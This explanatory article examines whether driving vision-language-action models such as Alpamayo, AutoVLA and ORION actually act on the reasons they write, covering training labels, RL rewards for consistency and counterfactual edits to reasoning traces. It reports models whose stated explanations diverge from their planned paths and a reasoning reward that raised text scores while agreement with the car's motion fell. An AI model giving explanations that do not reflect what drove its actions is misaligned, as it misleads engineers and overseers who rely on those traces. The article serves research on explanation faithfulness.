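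*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* describes Alpamayo, a family of models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which a language model writes one sentence about the cause of the manoeuvre and a second network produces the trajectory. The second network uses diffusion, which refines random noise step by step into a path. Its input is the language model's internal values, which carry information about both the sentence and the scene, so it could learn to rely on the scene information alone.

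In ORION, the connection between text and trajectory is narrower. The language model answers questions about the scene, then produces a special planning token. A separate planner turns the internal values at that token into a trajectory. According to *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026), these values form a single list of 4,096 numbers, so the text can affect the trajectory only through the information that the list retains from it. The list also contains information taken directly from the images, and it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which information came from which source.

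ORION's planner produces one path for each possible route command, and the actual command selects one of them. The language model does not receive this command, so its text is the same whether the car turns left or drives straight ahead, and it cannot explain that choice.

Two papers describe the fourth design, OmniDrive, differently. The coupling study describes a planning head (a separate output network) that does not use the reasoning text, so its text-editing experiments left out OmniDrive. The *OmniDrive* paper (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead describes models that write their waypoints as text. But in its sample training answer, the waypoints come before the justification: "This trajectory ensures that you remain in your current straight lane". A model that copies this order writes the path before the reason, so on either account the justification can't have shaped the trajectory.

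If a multimodal language model writes "the light is red" and brakes, the sentence and the braking may agree only because both come from the same images. Tang and colleagues call this risk post-hoc rationalisation, where the text looks like reasoning but a separate planner or output network produced the action. One possible response, proposed in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), is to keep the language model outside a finished planner and let it pass on only facts about the scene that can be checked independently. Researchers can then measure how each fact changes the candidate paths.

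### Training a model to act on language

A direct connection does not guarantee that a model uses it. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain the problem in *SimLingo* using instructions. Suppose a recording shows a car stopping at a red light, and someone later labels it with the instruction "Stop at the light." The model can predict the recorded stop from the image alone, so it can ignore the instruction. The same applies to a reasoning trace written to fit a recorded drive.

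Action Dreaming is a training task that teaches the model to follow instructions. It starts from one recorded moment in CARLA and simulates several futures for the ego vehicle, such as speeding up, changing lanes or driving straight at a traffic cone. Each future is paired with its own instruction. Because the image is the same for all of them, the model has to use the instruction to determine which trajectory to produce. The car never drives the dangerous trajectories, and in another mode the model learns to reject the instructions that call for them.

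In a simulated town not used in training, SimLingo followed 73% of such instructions. A version trained only on CARLA's ordinary route commands followed 25% or 28% (the paper gives both figures). Instructions from outside the model can therefore steer SimLingo. In ordinary driving, the model first writes a commentary on what it should do and why, then produces waypoints. The test does not measure how much those waypoints depend on the model's own commentary, and writing the commentary gave no statistically significant improvement in driving.

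### Imitating explanations as well as drives

For all their differences, these models learn to drive mainly by imitation. In the symbols used above, the main loss in AutoVLA's first stage of training is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{J+K}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log p_\theta(r_j\mid r_{<j},x)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(a_k\mid a_{<k},r,x)\right]$$

The first sum runs over the $J$ tokens of a stored explanation, and the second over the $K$ action tokens that reproduce a recorded path. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to both sets of tokens. This is behaviour cloning of words as well as actions, and the formula does not require the actions to depend on the words.

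Some training goes beyond copying human drivers. Fu and colleagues also penalise ORION for planning trajectories that collide or leave the road, and AutoVLA's RL post-training on one dataset rewards a high NAVSIM score. On Waymo's dataset, however, AutoVLA's reward is based on ADE and increases as the planned path gets closer to the one the human took, so reinforcement learning there still trains the model to imitate.

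The AutoMoT experiments suggest that an off-the-shelf vision-language model, with its general knowledge from the internet, can already answer many questions about a traffic scene but still needs training on driving data to plan well.

Multimodal language models can therefore still rely on the shortcuts of imitation learning. In open-loop tests on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city drives, one OmniDrive model had an average error of 2.34 metres without ego status and 0.40 metres with it. Ego-MLP, a small network that receives ego status and no images, had an error of 0.35 metres. Wang and colleagues conclude that large language models overfit to ego status more easily than other planners. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) analysed OmniDrive's attention weights and found that planning relied more on text in the prompt than on the images, although attention is only weak evidence of influence.

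Adding language does not always change how well a model drives. Renz and colleagues trained SimLingo without language tasks and got a Bench2Drive score of 84.7, against 85.1 for the full model, a difference well within the variation between training runs. On one of its datasets, AutoVLA gained from reasoning only with more than about 50,000 training examples. Training ORION to answer questions about the scene raised its score from 74.1 to 77.7. In a separate comparison, training its vision module to recognise the traffic state, such as the colour of a light, raised the score from 56.3 to 74.7 without any reasoning text.

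### Where the explanations come from

Drivers in ordinary recordings don't say why they brake, so people or software must add the reasons later. For BDD-X, an early dataset from 2018, annotators watched dashcam videos and wrote what the car was doing and why. DriveLM, which many later projects reuse, has about 300,000 image-question pairs covering what is in the scene, what will happen next and what the car should do. Its real-world part comes from nuScenes drives.

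Newer projects use other models to do most of the writing. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the expert's trajectory and asked it to explain why that trajectory was safe. Fu and colleagues used another vision-language model to generate ORION's questions and answers automatically. For AutoVLA, Zhou and colleagues showed a much larger model the scene, gave it the driver's actual action as a hint, and had it write reasoning that led to that action. The hint reduced nonsensical answers, but it also means that the labelling model was given the action before it wrote the reasoning.

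Suppose the driver at the red light began to brake because the pedestrian looked about to step out, and noticed the light a moment later. An annotator who sees a red light and a braking car will probably write "Braking for the red light." The label is readable, true of the scene and consistent with the motion, but it gives the wrong reason. Nothing in the recording could correct it, because the driver's path would be the same either way.

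Human reviewers checked 3,000 of AutoVLA's explanations and accepted 88.8%, judging whether each identified the important objects, gave sound causal reasoning and stated the right action. They could reject an explanation that misread the scene, but, like the model, they had no access to the driver's thoughts, so they couldn't check whether the explanation matched them.

Explanations can be more reliable when the expert is a program. DriveCoT takes its reasoning labels from the rule-based program that drove the car in CARLA. SimLingo's commentary labels draw on similar information. If the program slowed down for a vehicle ahead, the label can name that vehicle, although other parts of the label come from the resulting path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes a general rule that reasoning labels should come from the mechanism that determined the motion. Its rule-based planner outputs a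 trajectory and a record of the constraints, candidate paths and safety checks behind it, and a second step converts that record into text.

Such a label can faithfully explain what the program did, but the network trained on it has its own inputs and shortcuts. The network may brake when the program would and give the same reason, yet actually be braking because the car's speed is already falling.

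## Training a model to state causes before it plans

Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2025, writes a sentence or two about the cause of a manoeuvre and then plans the path. Its developers wanted the explanations to account for the recorded driving and the planned paths to match the explanations. They pursued the first goal mainly through the training labels and the second through reinforcement learning in post-training.

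### What was wrong with the older labels

The team first looked at existing datasets of driving explanations. Some explanations give only vague advice, such as one that describes a person pushing a trolley towards the car and advises caution, which could mean braking, swerving or carrying on. Others list facts with no bearing on the decision, such as sunny weather. A few contradict what the car did. For example, one gives construction cones and a digger ahead as the reason for keeping the same speed.

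A less obvious fault arises when annotators watch the whole video before writing. Suppose the pedestrian at the red light steps into the road two seconds after the driver starts to brake. An annotator who has seen this may write "Braking for a pedestrian in the road", although the pedestrian was still on the kerb when the driver decided to brake. A model trained on that label learns to explain its decisions by events that haven't happened yet. The team calls this causal confusion, but it differs from the error de Haan and colleagues described.

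### Chain of Causation labels

The replacement labels, called Chain of Causation, tie a driving decision to evidence that was visible beforehand. Each label covers eight seconds of video. A human annotator first watches only the opening two seconds and marks anything that might affect the driving, such as a light, a sign or a cyclist. The annotator then watches the other six seconds, discards the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe, and picks the driver's first decision from a list of seven about speed and eight about steering. A label can contain at most one of each. Finally, the annotator writes a short trace that cites only the marked evidence and, where relevant, the route or a traffic rule.

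For the red-light scene, a label might look like this:

| Part of the label | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Red light for the car's lane, stop line ahead, pedestrian standing at the kerb |
| Speed decision | Stop for a fixed constraint |
| Steering decision | None |
| Trace | Stop at the line because the light is red |

The released model's traces follow the same pattern. *Alpamayo*, a blog post by the software company Spyrosoft, quotes one for a similar scene: "Stop at the stop line – the straight traffic light is red."

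Neither trace mentions a pedestrian. The labelling rules allow only factors that directly influenced the decision, and the list has separate entries for stopping for a red light and yielding to a person. The new format excludes causes that came after the decision, but like the older labels, it can't show what the driver was thinking.

The timing of the labels also makes the shortcut described earlier harder to learn from these clips. For a traffic light, annotators label the moment half a second before the driver starts to slow down, or the moment the light turns yellow or red if that comes later. The car hasn't started braking at that point, so a model can't predict the stop from the car's own motion. The shortcut is still available in much of the 80,000 hours of ordinary driving in the wider training set.

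The full dataset has 700,000 clips. The team considers it essential to have human-verified labels for roughly a tenth of the data, and uses large models such as GPT-5 to label at scale. The automatic labeller receives the video, the car's later path and a list of its movements. It is instructed to look for causes only in the first two seconds and to use the rest to identify the driver's decision. Like the model that wrote AutoVLA's explanations, it is therefore given the outcome before it produces a reason.

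To check the labels, the team had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions on 2,000 clips about whether the decision was right, whether the causes were present and whether those causes explained the decision. GPT-5's answers matched those of human judges 92% of the time. The structured traces scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. This is good evidence that the structured traces are better reasoned, though a model that grades the labels may miss the same errors as a model that helps write them.

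### From a sentence to a path

Alpamayo-R1's language backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained for robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes the trace. A second network, the action expert, then produces 64 pairs of numbers, one for every tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration $a_i$ and a curvature, which is how sharply the path bends. On a straight road the curvature is zero, and the speed $v$ and distance travelled $d$ follow from

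$$v_{i+1}=v_i+0.1\,a_i,\qquad d_{i+1}=d_i+0.05\,(v_i+v_{i+1})$$

In this form, the recorded driver's stop at the red light is 40 acceleration values of −2 metres per second squared, which bring the car from 8 metres per second to rest in 16 metres, followed by 24 zeros. The team had tried predicting positions directly, but sensor noise in the recorded positions disrupted training.

The action expert generates these numbers by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. In training, it receives a blend of the recorded sequence $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and learns the direction that leads from the noise to the recording:

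$$a_t = t\,a+(1-t)\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\Theta(a_t,x,r)-(a-\epsilon)\big\rVert$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording), $x$ is the observation and $r$ is the reasoning trace. $v_\Theta$ is the direction the network predicts, not a speed. If the noise for one value is 1 and the recorded acceleration is −2, the correct direction is −2 − 1 = −3. When driving, the network starts from noise and takes small steps. Ten steps of −0.3 would take this value from 1 to −2.

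The formula includes both $x$ and $r$ because the action expert takes as input the language model's internal values for the images, the car's motion and the trace. Spyrosoft argues that the model generates the trace first and that it "directly informs the trajectory output", so it isn't an after-the-fact summary. Because the trace comes first, it can influence the trajectory, but the loss doesn't require it to.

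Supervised fine-tuning on the Chain of Causation clips teaches the language model to copy each stored trace and then the recorded path, which it writes as 128 special tokens. As with AutoVLA, the model learns to imitate both words and actions. The language model uses those tokens only in training, and the car follows the action expert. The team reports that the fine-tuned model can still invent causes absent from the scene and plan paths that contradict its text.

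### Rewarding reasons, agreement and driving

RL post-training addresses both faults. For one recorded moment, the model generates $K$ outputs $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$, each with a trace and a trajectory, and each output receives a reward $r_i$. The training method, a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i=r_i-\bar r,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\beta A_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta A_j}}$$

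Training raises each output's probability in proportion to its weight $w_i$, while a penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version. The constant $\beta$ sets how much more weight the best outputs get than the others.

The reward has several parts. A large reasoning model compares the trace with the stored label and the latest camera images, then grades it from 0 to 5 on whether it describes the same behaviour and gives the same causes. A simple program checks that the trace and the trajectory are consistent. It converts the trajectory into basic movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "stop", works out the intended movement from the trace, and awards 1 if the two match in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. The trajectory reward penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

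Suppose the model writes "Stop at the line because the light is red" twice, once with plan A from the earlier example and once with plan B. The graders give both traces the same mark. Plan A's squared distances from the recorded positions add up to 21 and plan B's to 30, so plan A gets the smaller distance penalty, even though it rolls over the line. Plan B gets the higher consistency reward because only plan B stops. If plan B's total reward is 1 higher and $\beta$ is 1, plan B gets a weight of 0.73 and plan A 0.27. Here the text helps correct a fault of pure imitation. But plan A would also earn the consistency reward if its trace read "Slow down and continue", and then only the grade for reasoning would count against it.

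The team tested the rewards on a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters. The figures below describe its most likely output out of six:

| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
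| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row matters most for interpretability. Rewarding only good reasoning raised the text's scores a lot, but the car did what the text described less often. Someone who judged the model by reading its traces would have seen a large improvement, even though the traces now matched the car's motion less well. The consistency reward reversed this decline, and the paths also came closer to the human ones.

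NVIDIA's headline gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency come from the third row. Adding the safety reward reduces these gains slightly, to 42% and 34%, but leads to far fewer close encounters. Even then, about one output in six fails the consistency check.

The same kind of AI grader supplied both the training reward and the final marks, so the 45% gain shows that training hit its target, and independent judges might find a smaller gain. The grader also rewards resemblance to the label, so if the label names the light and the model correctly names the pedestrian, the model loses marks. The grader is not given the trajectory or the network's internal values, so its marks have no bearing on faithfulness. The 92% agreement with people doesn't validate these marks, because it concerns GPT-5's true-or-false answers about the labels.

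The consistency figure has a similar limit, since it measures whether the text and the path agree, not whether the text influenced the path. The reward also affects driving only indirectly, because RL works through the trajectory tokens in the language model, while the car follows the action expert's output.

### How much the reasoning improves driving

To measure the value of reasoning, the team fine-tuned the same starting model in different ways on the same clips. One version learned only trajectories, another learned to name basic movements first, and Alpamayo-R1 learned to write the full trace first. The measure was minADE, the error of the best of six attempted trajectories over six seconds. For the small model with route information, the results were:

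| Output | Ordinary test clips | Hard test clips |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Basic movements, then trajectory | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Causal trace, then trajectory | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

NVIDIA's claim of up to 12% better planning comes from the reduction on hard clips, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. The comparison is fair because the models had the same data and starting point. But about half of the gain appears when the model only names its movements, without giving any cause. For a larger model tested without route information, naming movements accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain. The rest could come from causal reasoning, the extra detail in the labels or the extra computation that writing about 40 tokens allows. Testing a version trained on equally long but irrelevant text would help to distinguish these explanations. So would testing a version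 that writes its trace after the trajectory, since the order made no significant difference to EMMA.

The measure is also generous. A car can follow only one trajectory, and choosing the best of six requires knowing where the human went.

For closed-loop testing, the team used AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and renders what the cameras would see if the car took a different path. The test used 75 difficult 20-second scenes. Other road users repeated their recorded movements, and the team excluded incidents more than four metres from the recorded path, where the images become unreliable. Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the trajectory-only version, and had close encounters in 3%, compared with 4%.

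The reported 35% reduction corresponds to about five scenes and is suggestive, with stated uncertainties of two and three percentage points. The reported 25% reduction corresponds to less than one scene. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but only from 0.86 to 0.87 when the team counted only those close encounters that were the car's fault. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the model family, presents the 35% as a reduction in close encounters, which overstates the safety result.

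Other design choices had effects at least as large. In a separate comparison, using flow matching instead of a decoder that wrote trajectory tokens raised the at-fault distance from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres and the share of comfortable accelerations from 44% to 97%. Increasing the backbone from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters cut the open-loop error by 11%. If Alpamayo drives better than another company's imitation-trained planner, the written reasons may therefore account for little of the difference.

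The team also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention. This shows that the system can run on a real vehicle, but it does not establish how often the system fails.

### Which released models had RL

NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, and the weights it released under the new name had no RL post-training, so people who test "Alpamayo" may be testing quite different models.

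| Released model | Size | RL post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion parameters | No |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (March 2026) | 10 billion | Yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge (November 2026) | 2-billion backbone plus action expert | Yes, including in closed-loop simulation |

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the page that accompanies the code, confirms that this model went through supervised training only. Any mismatch between its text and its path is therefore weak evidence about whether the consistency reward works. For example, a user called dedarrow reported that the model would write "nudge left to pass parked car" and then curve right, and suspected that the lack of RL was the cause. This explanation is plausible, but the report is anecdotal and does not compare the model with an RL-trained one.

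Alpamayo 1.5 adds the missing RL stage. According to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), it also accepts navigation instructions in plain language and answers questions about the scene. How much RL improved this larger model is unclear. The model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), repeats the 45% and 37% figures from the half-billion-parameter experiment, with the note "TODO: update the number when have 10B model." In NVIDIA's overview, the distance between incidents in AlpaSim rises from 0.73 for Alpamayo 1 to 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5, but the new version also has a different backbone, so the rise can't be attributed to RL alone.

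Results in the same overview suggest that better reasoning text does not necessarily mean better driving. On NVIDIA's benchmark for reasoning about unusual scenes, the specialised driving model Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.414 and its 34-billion-parameter successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 0.433. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored higher than both, at 0.502.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that closed-loop reinforcement learning improved the driving of Alpamayo 2 Edge, the version meant for the car, by 48.9% over the best version without it. In this training, the model drives in a simulator and its reward depends on what happens. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *How to Post-Train Autonomous Vehicle Models in Closed Loop* include a weight of −5 for leaving the road and only −0.01 for distance from the human's path. Such training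 moves the model away from imitation and lets it practise recovering from its own errors. The 48.9% gain comes from this practice and does not measure what reasoning contributes.

AlpaJudge, a grading model that NVIDIA calibrated against human judgements, is used in developing Alpamayo 2 Edge to evaluate traces, select training examples and provide rewards. Using one model for all three tasks is efficient, but if AlpaJudge tends to accept a certain kind of bad explanation, it will select such explanations for training, reward them and then rate them highly in evaluation.

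### What a written reason costs

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to go from images to trajectory on a workstation graphics card. It takes about 20 milliseconds to process the images and other inputs, 70 to write a 40-token trace, and about 9 to generate the path. Without the trace, it takes 29 milliseconds. At 8 metres per second, the car in the red-light example covers 0.8 metres in 99 milliseconds, far less than during one of AutoVLA's long deliberations. The delay is small because the trace is short. At the same speed per token, a 400-token explanation would take 0.7 seconds.

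Hardware in a car is more limited. Although Alpamayo 2 Edge is a small model, its latency on NVIDIA's in-vehicle computer is 160 to 190 milliseconds, according to an automatically generated summary on the company's page. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports that the largest model uses more than 70 gigabytes of memory at its peak.

NVIDIA's overview, which predates Alpamayo 2 Edge, describes the earlier models as teachers that run in data centres and train smaller models to run in vehicles. This solves the hardware problem, but if the student learns only to copy the teacher's paths, the teacher's reasoning trace explains at best the teacher's decision, not the student's.

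The simplest way to save time is to generate a shorter trace, which is also quicker to read, but its omissions are ambiguous. If Alpamayo's trace includes the red light but not the pedestrian, the reader can't tell whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or omitted them because the light was reason enough to stop.

Developers can also keep the written reasoning and generate it faster. WAM-Diff2, from Fudan University and the Chinese company Yinwang, generates up to 32 tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. The team increased the block size gradually, because an abrupt switch to large blocks cut the model's NAVSIM score from 88.1 to 84.1. 机器之心's *解码提速15.1倍、多任务性能不降* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, reports that the new method raised the speed from 44.5 to 124.8 tokens per second, and that software optimisation raised it to 673. A 40-token trace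 would then take about 0.06 seconds instead of 0.9. But tokens in the same block can influence each other in both directions, so if a reason and a waypoint shared a block, placing the reason first would no longer show that the model produced it first.

Adaptive models, such as Alpamayo 2 Edge and AdaThinkDrive, write a reasoning trace only when they classify a situation as needing one. Tang and colleagues report that AdaThinkDrive scored 90.3 on NAVSIM. Skipping the trace loses little on an empty road. But a planner that fails to detect a cyclist may treat the scene as routine and write nothing, so an investigator would have no trace to explain what it did or why it skipped the reasoning.

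A more radical option replaces the sentences with internal vectors, lists of numbers that the model computes between seeing the scene and planning the path. OneVL uses six such positions, four for visual information and two for language. Tang and colleagues report that it scored 88.84 on NAVSIM, slightly above the 88.29 of a version with written reasoning, and took about a third less time (4.46 seconds against 6.58). Both versions are still far too slow for the red-light example. Tang and colleagues, who also work at NVIDIA, suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a training aid that the model can later do without. Without it, researchers trying to understand a decision largely have to rely on probes and similar methods, as they do with an ordinary imitation-trained planner.

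### The argument over language in the Chinese car industry

These drawbacks are part of a wider dispute in China, where carmakers are selling both driving VLAs and end-to-end systems without a language component. In August 2026, the motor-industry newspaper 中国汽车报 presented the dispute as a trade-off between explainable decisions and humanlike intuition (*VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？*).

Supporters of systems without language argue that a direct path from sensors to controls has fewer parts that can fail, responds faster and drives more like a person. They concede that such a system is hard to debug when it behaves strangely, and that it can struggle in situations that require interpretation or logic. Supporters of VLAs answer that language helps a car understand unusual scenes, follow spoken requests and explain its actions to engineers and passengers. Critics reply that adding a language module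 doesn't create an architecture designed for driving, and that the result may still not be safe and reliable enough for cars.

Alpamayo's results support parts of both positions. Training with causal traces improved planning on hard clips, and generating a trace can now take less than a tenth of a second on a fast processor. But much of the planning gain came from naming the manoeuvre, and rewarding only the quality of the explanations made them match the car's motion less well. The case for explainability also assumes that the trace gives the real reason for the decision. If it doesn't, an engineer who debugs the car by reading its traces could fix the wrong fault.

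## Whether changing the stated reasoning changes the trajectory

Alpamayo's consistency reward makes the text and the trajectory agree more often, but they may agree only because both depend on the same images. Researchers test whether the text influences the trajectory by replacing "Stop at the line because the light is red" with "Continue because the light is green" and letting the model finish its plan. They keep the camera images and the car's recent motion the same. If the new trajectory still stops at the line, the model could plan that stop without the original sentence.

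Experiments that change the stated reasoning have reached seemingly incompatible conclusions, from a strong causal effect on the trajectory to none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers changed and how they measured the result.

### Why researchers edit the text

*Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor input of an Alpamayo model in eight ways on 1,996 recorded clips. The trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average when the disturbance changed the model's explanation, and by 4.1 metres when it didn't. A change in the text may therefore be a useful warning sign. But the result doesn't show that the text affects the path, because a disturbance that hides a traffic light could alter both without either affecting the other.

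Editing only the text rules this out. In the notation used earlier, a model normally generates a trace $r$ from its input $x$, and then a trajectory $a$ from both. Overwriting the trace with a chosen text $r'$ is an intervention, written $do(r=r')$. Foutter and colleagues use it to define mechanistic faithfulness, the strictest version of the idea. For a trace with a single step, their condition comes down to

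$$p(a\mid do(r=r'),x)=p(a\mid r')$$

The right-hand side has no $x$, so once the text is fixed, the scene can't affect the trajectory by any other route.

None of the driving VLAs in these experiments plans from its stated reasoning alone, and probably none should. The sentence "Stop at the line" doesn't give the distance to the line, so a planner that received only that sentence couldn't place its waypoints. The experiments measure how far an edit to the reasoning moves the plan and, in some cases, in which direction.

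### Five edits to the model's own words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Of the two Alpamayo models, only Alpamayo 1.5 had RL post-training.

Each model first wrote its own trace for a scene, and the team then changed the trace in five ways. Applied to the red-light sentence, the edits might look like this:

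| Edit | What the model receives instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No text | |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens, same length | A column of full stops |
| Rewrite | A different decision, written by another language model | "Continue because the light is green" |
| Negation | A fixed template that denies the decision | "There is no need to stop, so keep the current speed" |
| Swap | The decision sentence from another scene | "Nudge left to pass the parked van" |

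Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler tests whether the model needs any meaningful text. The other three edits leave a fluent sentence in place but change the decision it states. The team used a separate language model to classify the decisions, to check that each rewrite or negation had changed one.

A language model can also react to new wording that means the same thing. To allow for this, the team had each trace paraphrased and measured how far the paraphrase moved the plan. For an edit $T$, the reported effect is

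$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,\,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{para}},\,a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the plan that follows the model's own trace, $a_T$ the plan after the edit and $a_{\text{para}}$ the plan after the paraphrase. $D$ is the distance between two plans, calculated like ADE but without a human driver's trajectory. If an edit moves the plan by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. Both plans in each comparison used the same random seed, so random noise in a diffusion planner couldn't account for the difference. The team repeated the tests with three seeds.

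Effects in metres are hard to compare across models, because some plan further ahead or react more strongly to any change. Manalu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each model's plan moved when they blanked the cameras. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's plan 0.639 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is about 19% of the 3.28 metres the plan moved when the cameras were blanked.

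The table gives all the effects on this scale. DriveLM supplied 799 test scenes and PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of real drives, supplied 349.

| Model and test data | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negation | Blanked cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
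| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's and ORION's plans change more when their reasoning text is deleted or replaced with filler than when its meaning is changed. Averaged over their three rows, deletion and filler have an effect of 15.7%, compared with 3.3% for edits that change the decision. ORION's plan moves slightly less when its stated decision is changed than when it is only paraphrased. The effect of removing the text doesn't show that these models use its meaning, because missing text is an unusual input and the plan may move for that reason alone.

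Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its trace changes the plan no more than rewording the trace does, but all three kinds of contradicting edit clearly change the plan. The model seems able to plan without a trace, but it gives some weight to one when it is present. Alpamayo 1 falls in between, as its plan changes considerably after rewrites but little after swaps or negations.

### How small is 19%?

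Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. The camera scale supports this in that the images affect the plan far more than the words do. But it can't measure what share of the decision comes from the text, because even a model that followed the text wouldn't always change its plan much.

An average change of 0.64 metres could mean that the model follows most small edits or that it largely ignores big ones. In the recorded stop at the red light, the car's positions are 7, 12, 15 and 16 metres. A model that fully followed the edited text "Continue at the current speed" would plan 8, 16, 24 and 32 metres, an average change of 7.5 metres. The change is much smaller when a car plans to pass a parked van by moving half a metre to the left and the text is edited to "nudge right". Even if the model follows that edit completely, the two plans are never more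 than about a metre apart. To measure how closely the model follows edits, researchers would need to compare each edited plan with one that carries out the edited text.

The distance $D$ also ignores the direction of a change, so a plan that speeds up after the word "stop" scores as high as one that slows down by the same amount. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to all three decision edits than to the paraphrase control, which is good evidence that the meaning of the reasoning affects its plan, but weaker evidence that the car does what the new sentence describes.

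### Erasing the object named in the trace

Manalu and colleagues also ran a test in which they edited the images rather than the trace, and let the model write a new trace. They chose scenes in which the original trace gave a single physical object as the reason for the manoeuvre. They then used an image-editing model to erase that object, with its shadows and reflections, from every camera view and frame. They rejected edits that left visible signs of the object, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

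The new traces no longer cited the erased objects as present or relevant. This shows that the text responds to the images rather than repeating a stock phrase for that kind of street. But the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original trace described nudging right because a stopped truck blocked the left of the lane. With the truck erased, the trace described nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

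That example casts doubt on the original explanation as well as the new one. If the truck was the reason for the nudge, removing it should remove the nudge, unless something else in the scene called for the same path. Manalu and colleagues found these mismatches by inspection and give no rate, so it is hard to judge how often the text changes but the plan doesn't.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

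In a simpler comparison, Manalu and colleagues left the traces unedited. They took those that stated a move to the left or right and checked which side of the car's starting direction the planned path ended on.

| Model and test data | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | |
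| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The gap is the difference between the median endpoints of the two groups. For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicts the endpoint no better than chance, which seems a serious failure for a model trained to make its text and path agree.

However, the measure can misclassify small movements on curved roads because it ignores the shape of the lane. On a bend of radius $R$, a car that stays in the centre of its lane for a distance $s$ ends up about $s^2/2R$ to the side of its original heading. At 8 metres per second, Alpamayo's 6.4-second plan covers 51 metres. Even on a gentle bend of 500-metre radius, the endpoint is 2.6 metres to the side, much more than a typical nudge. On a road that bends right, the measure therefore counts a car that correctly nudges left as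 having gone right.

Yu and colleagues describe one such case, in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading, but it moved left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. When people compared 100 of the model's reliable traces with the planned paths, taking the road into account, they judged 74 to be consistent. This suggests that 46% is probably too pessimistic, although the two rates measure different things because the 100 traces also include decisions about speed.

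Bends don't fully explain the result. They spread out the endpoints of both groups, but if left and right bends are about equally common, they shouldn't remove a consistent gap between the medians. That gap would disappear if the car moved around an obstacle and returned to the centre of the lane within 6.4 seconds, or if the model's text didn't affect its trajectory.

The same caution applies to AutoVLA's high score. A gap of 7 metres suggests that many of its stated moves were turns at junctions, where bends in the lane matter less. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which its text and path can each follow independently. This would explain why its text matches its direction so well even though changing the text barely changes its plan.

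### Injecting a reason to brake on an empty road

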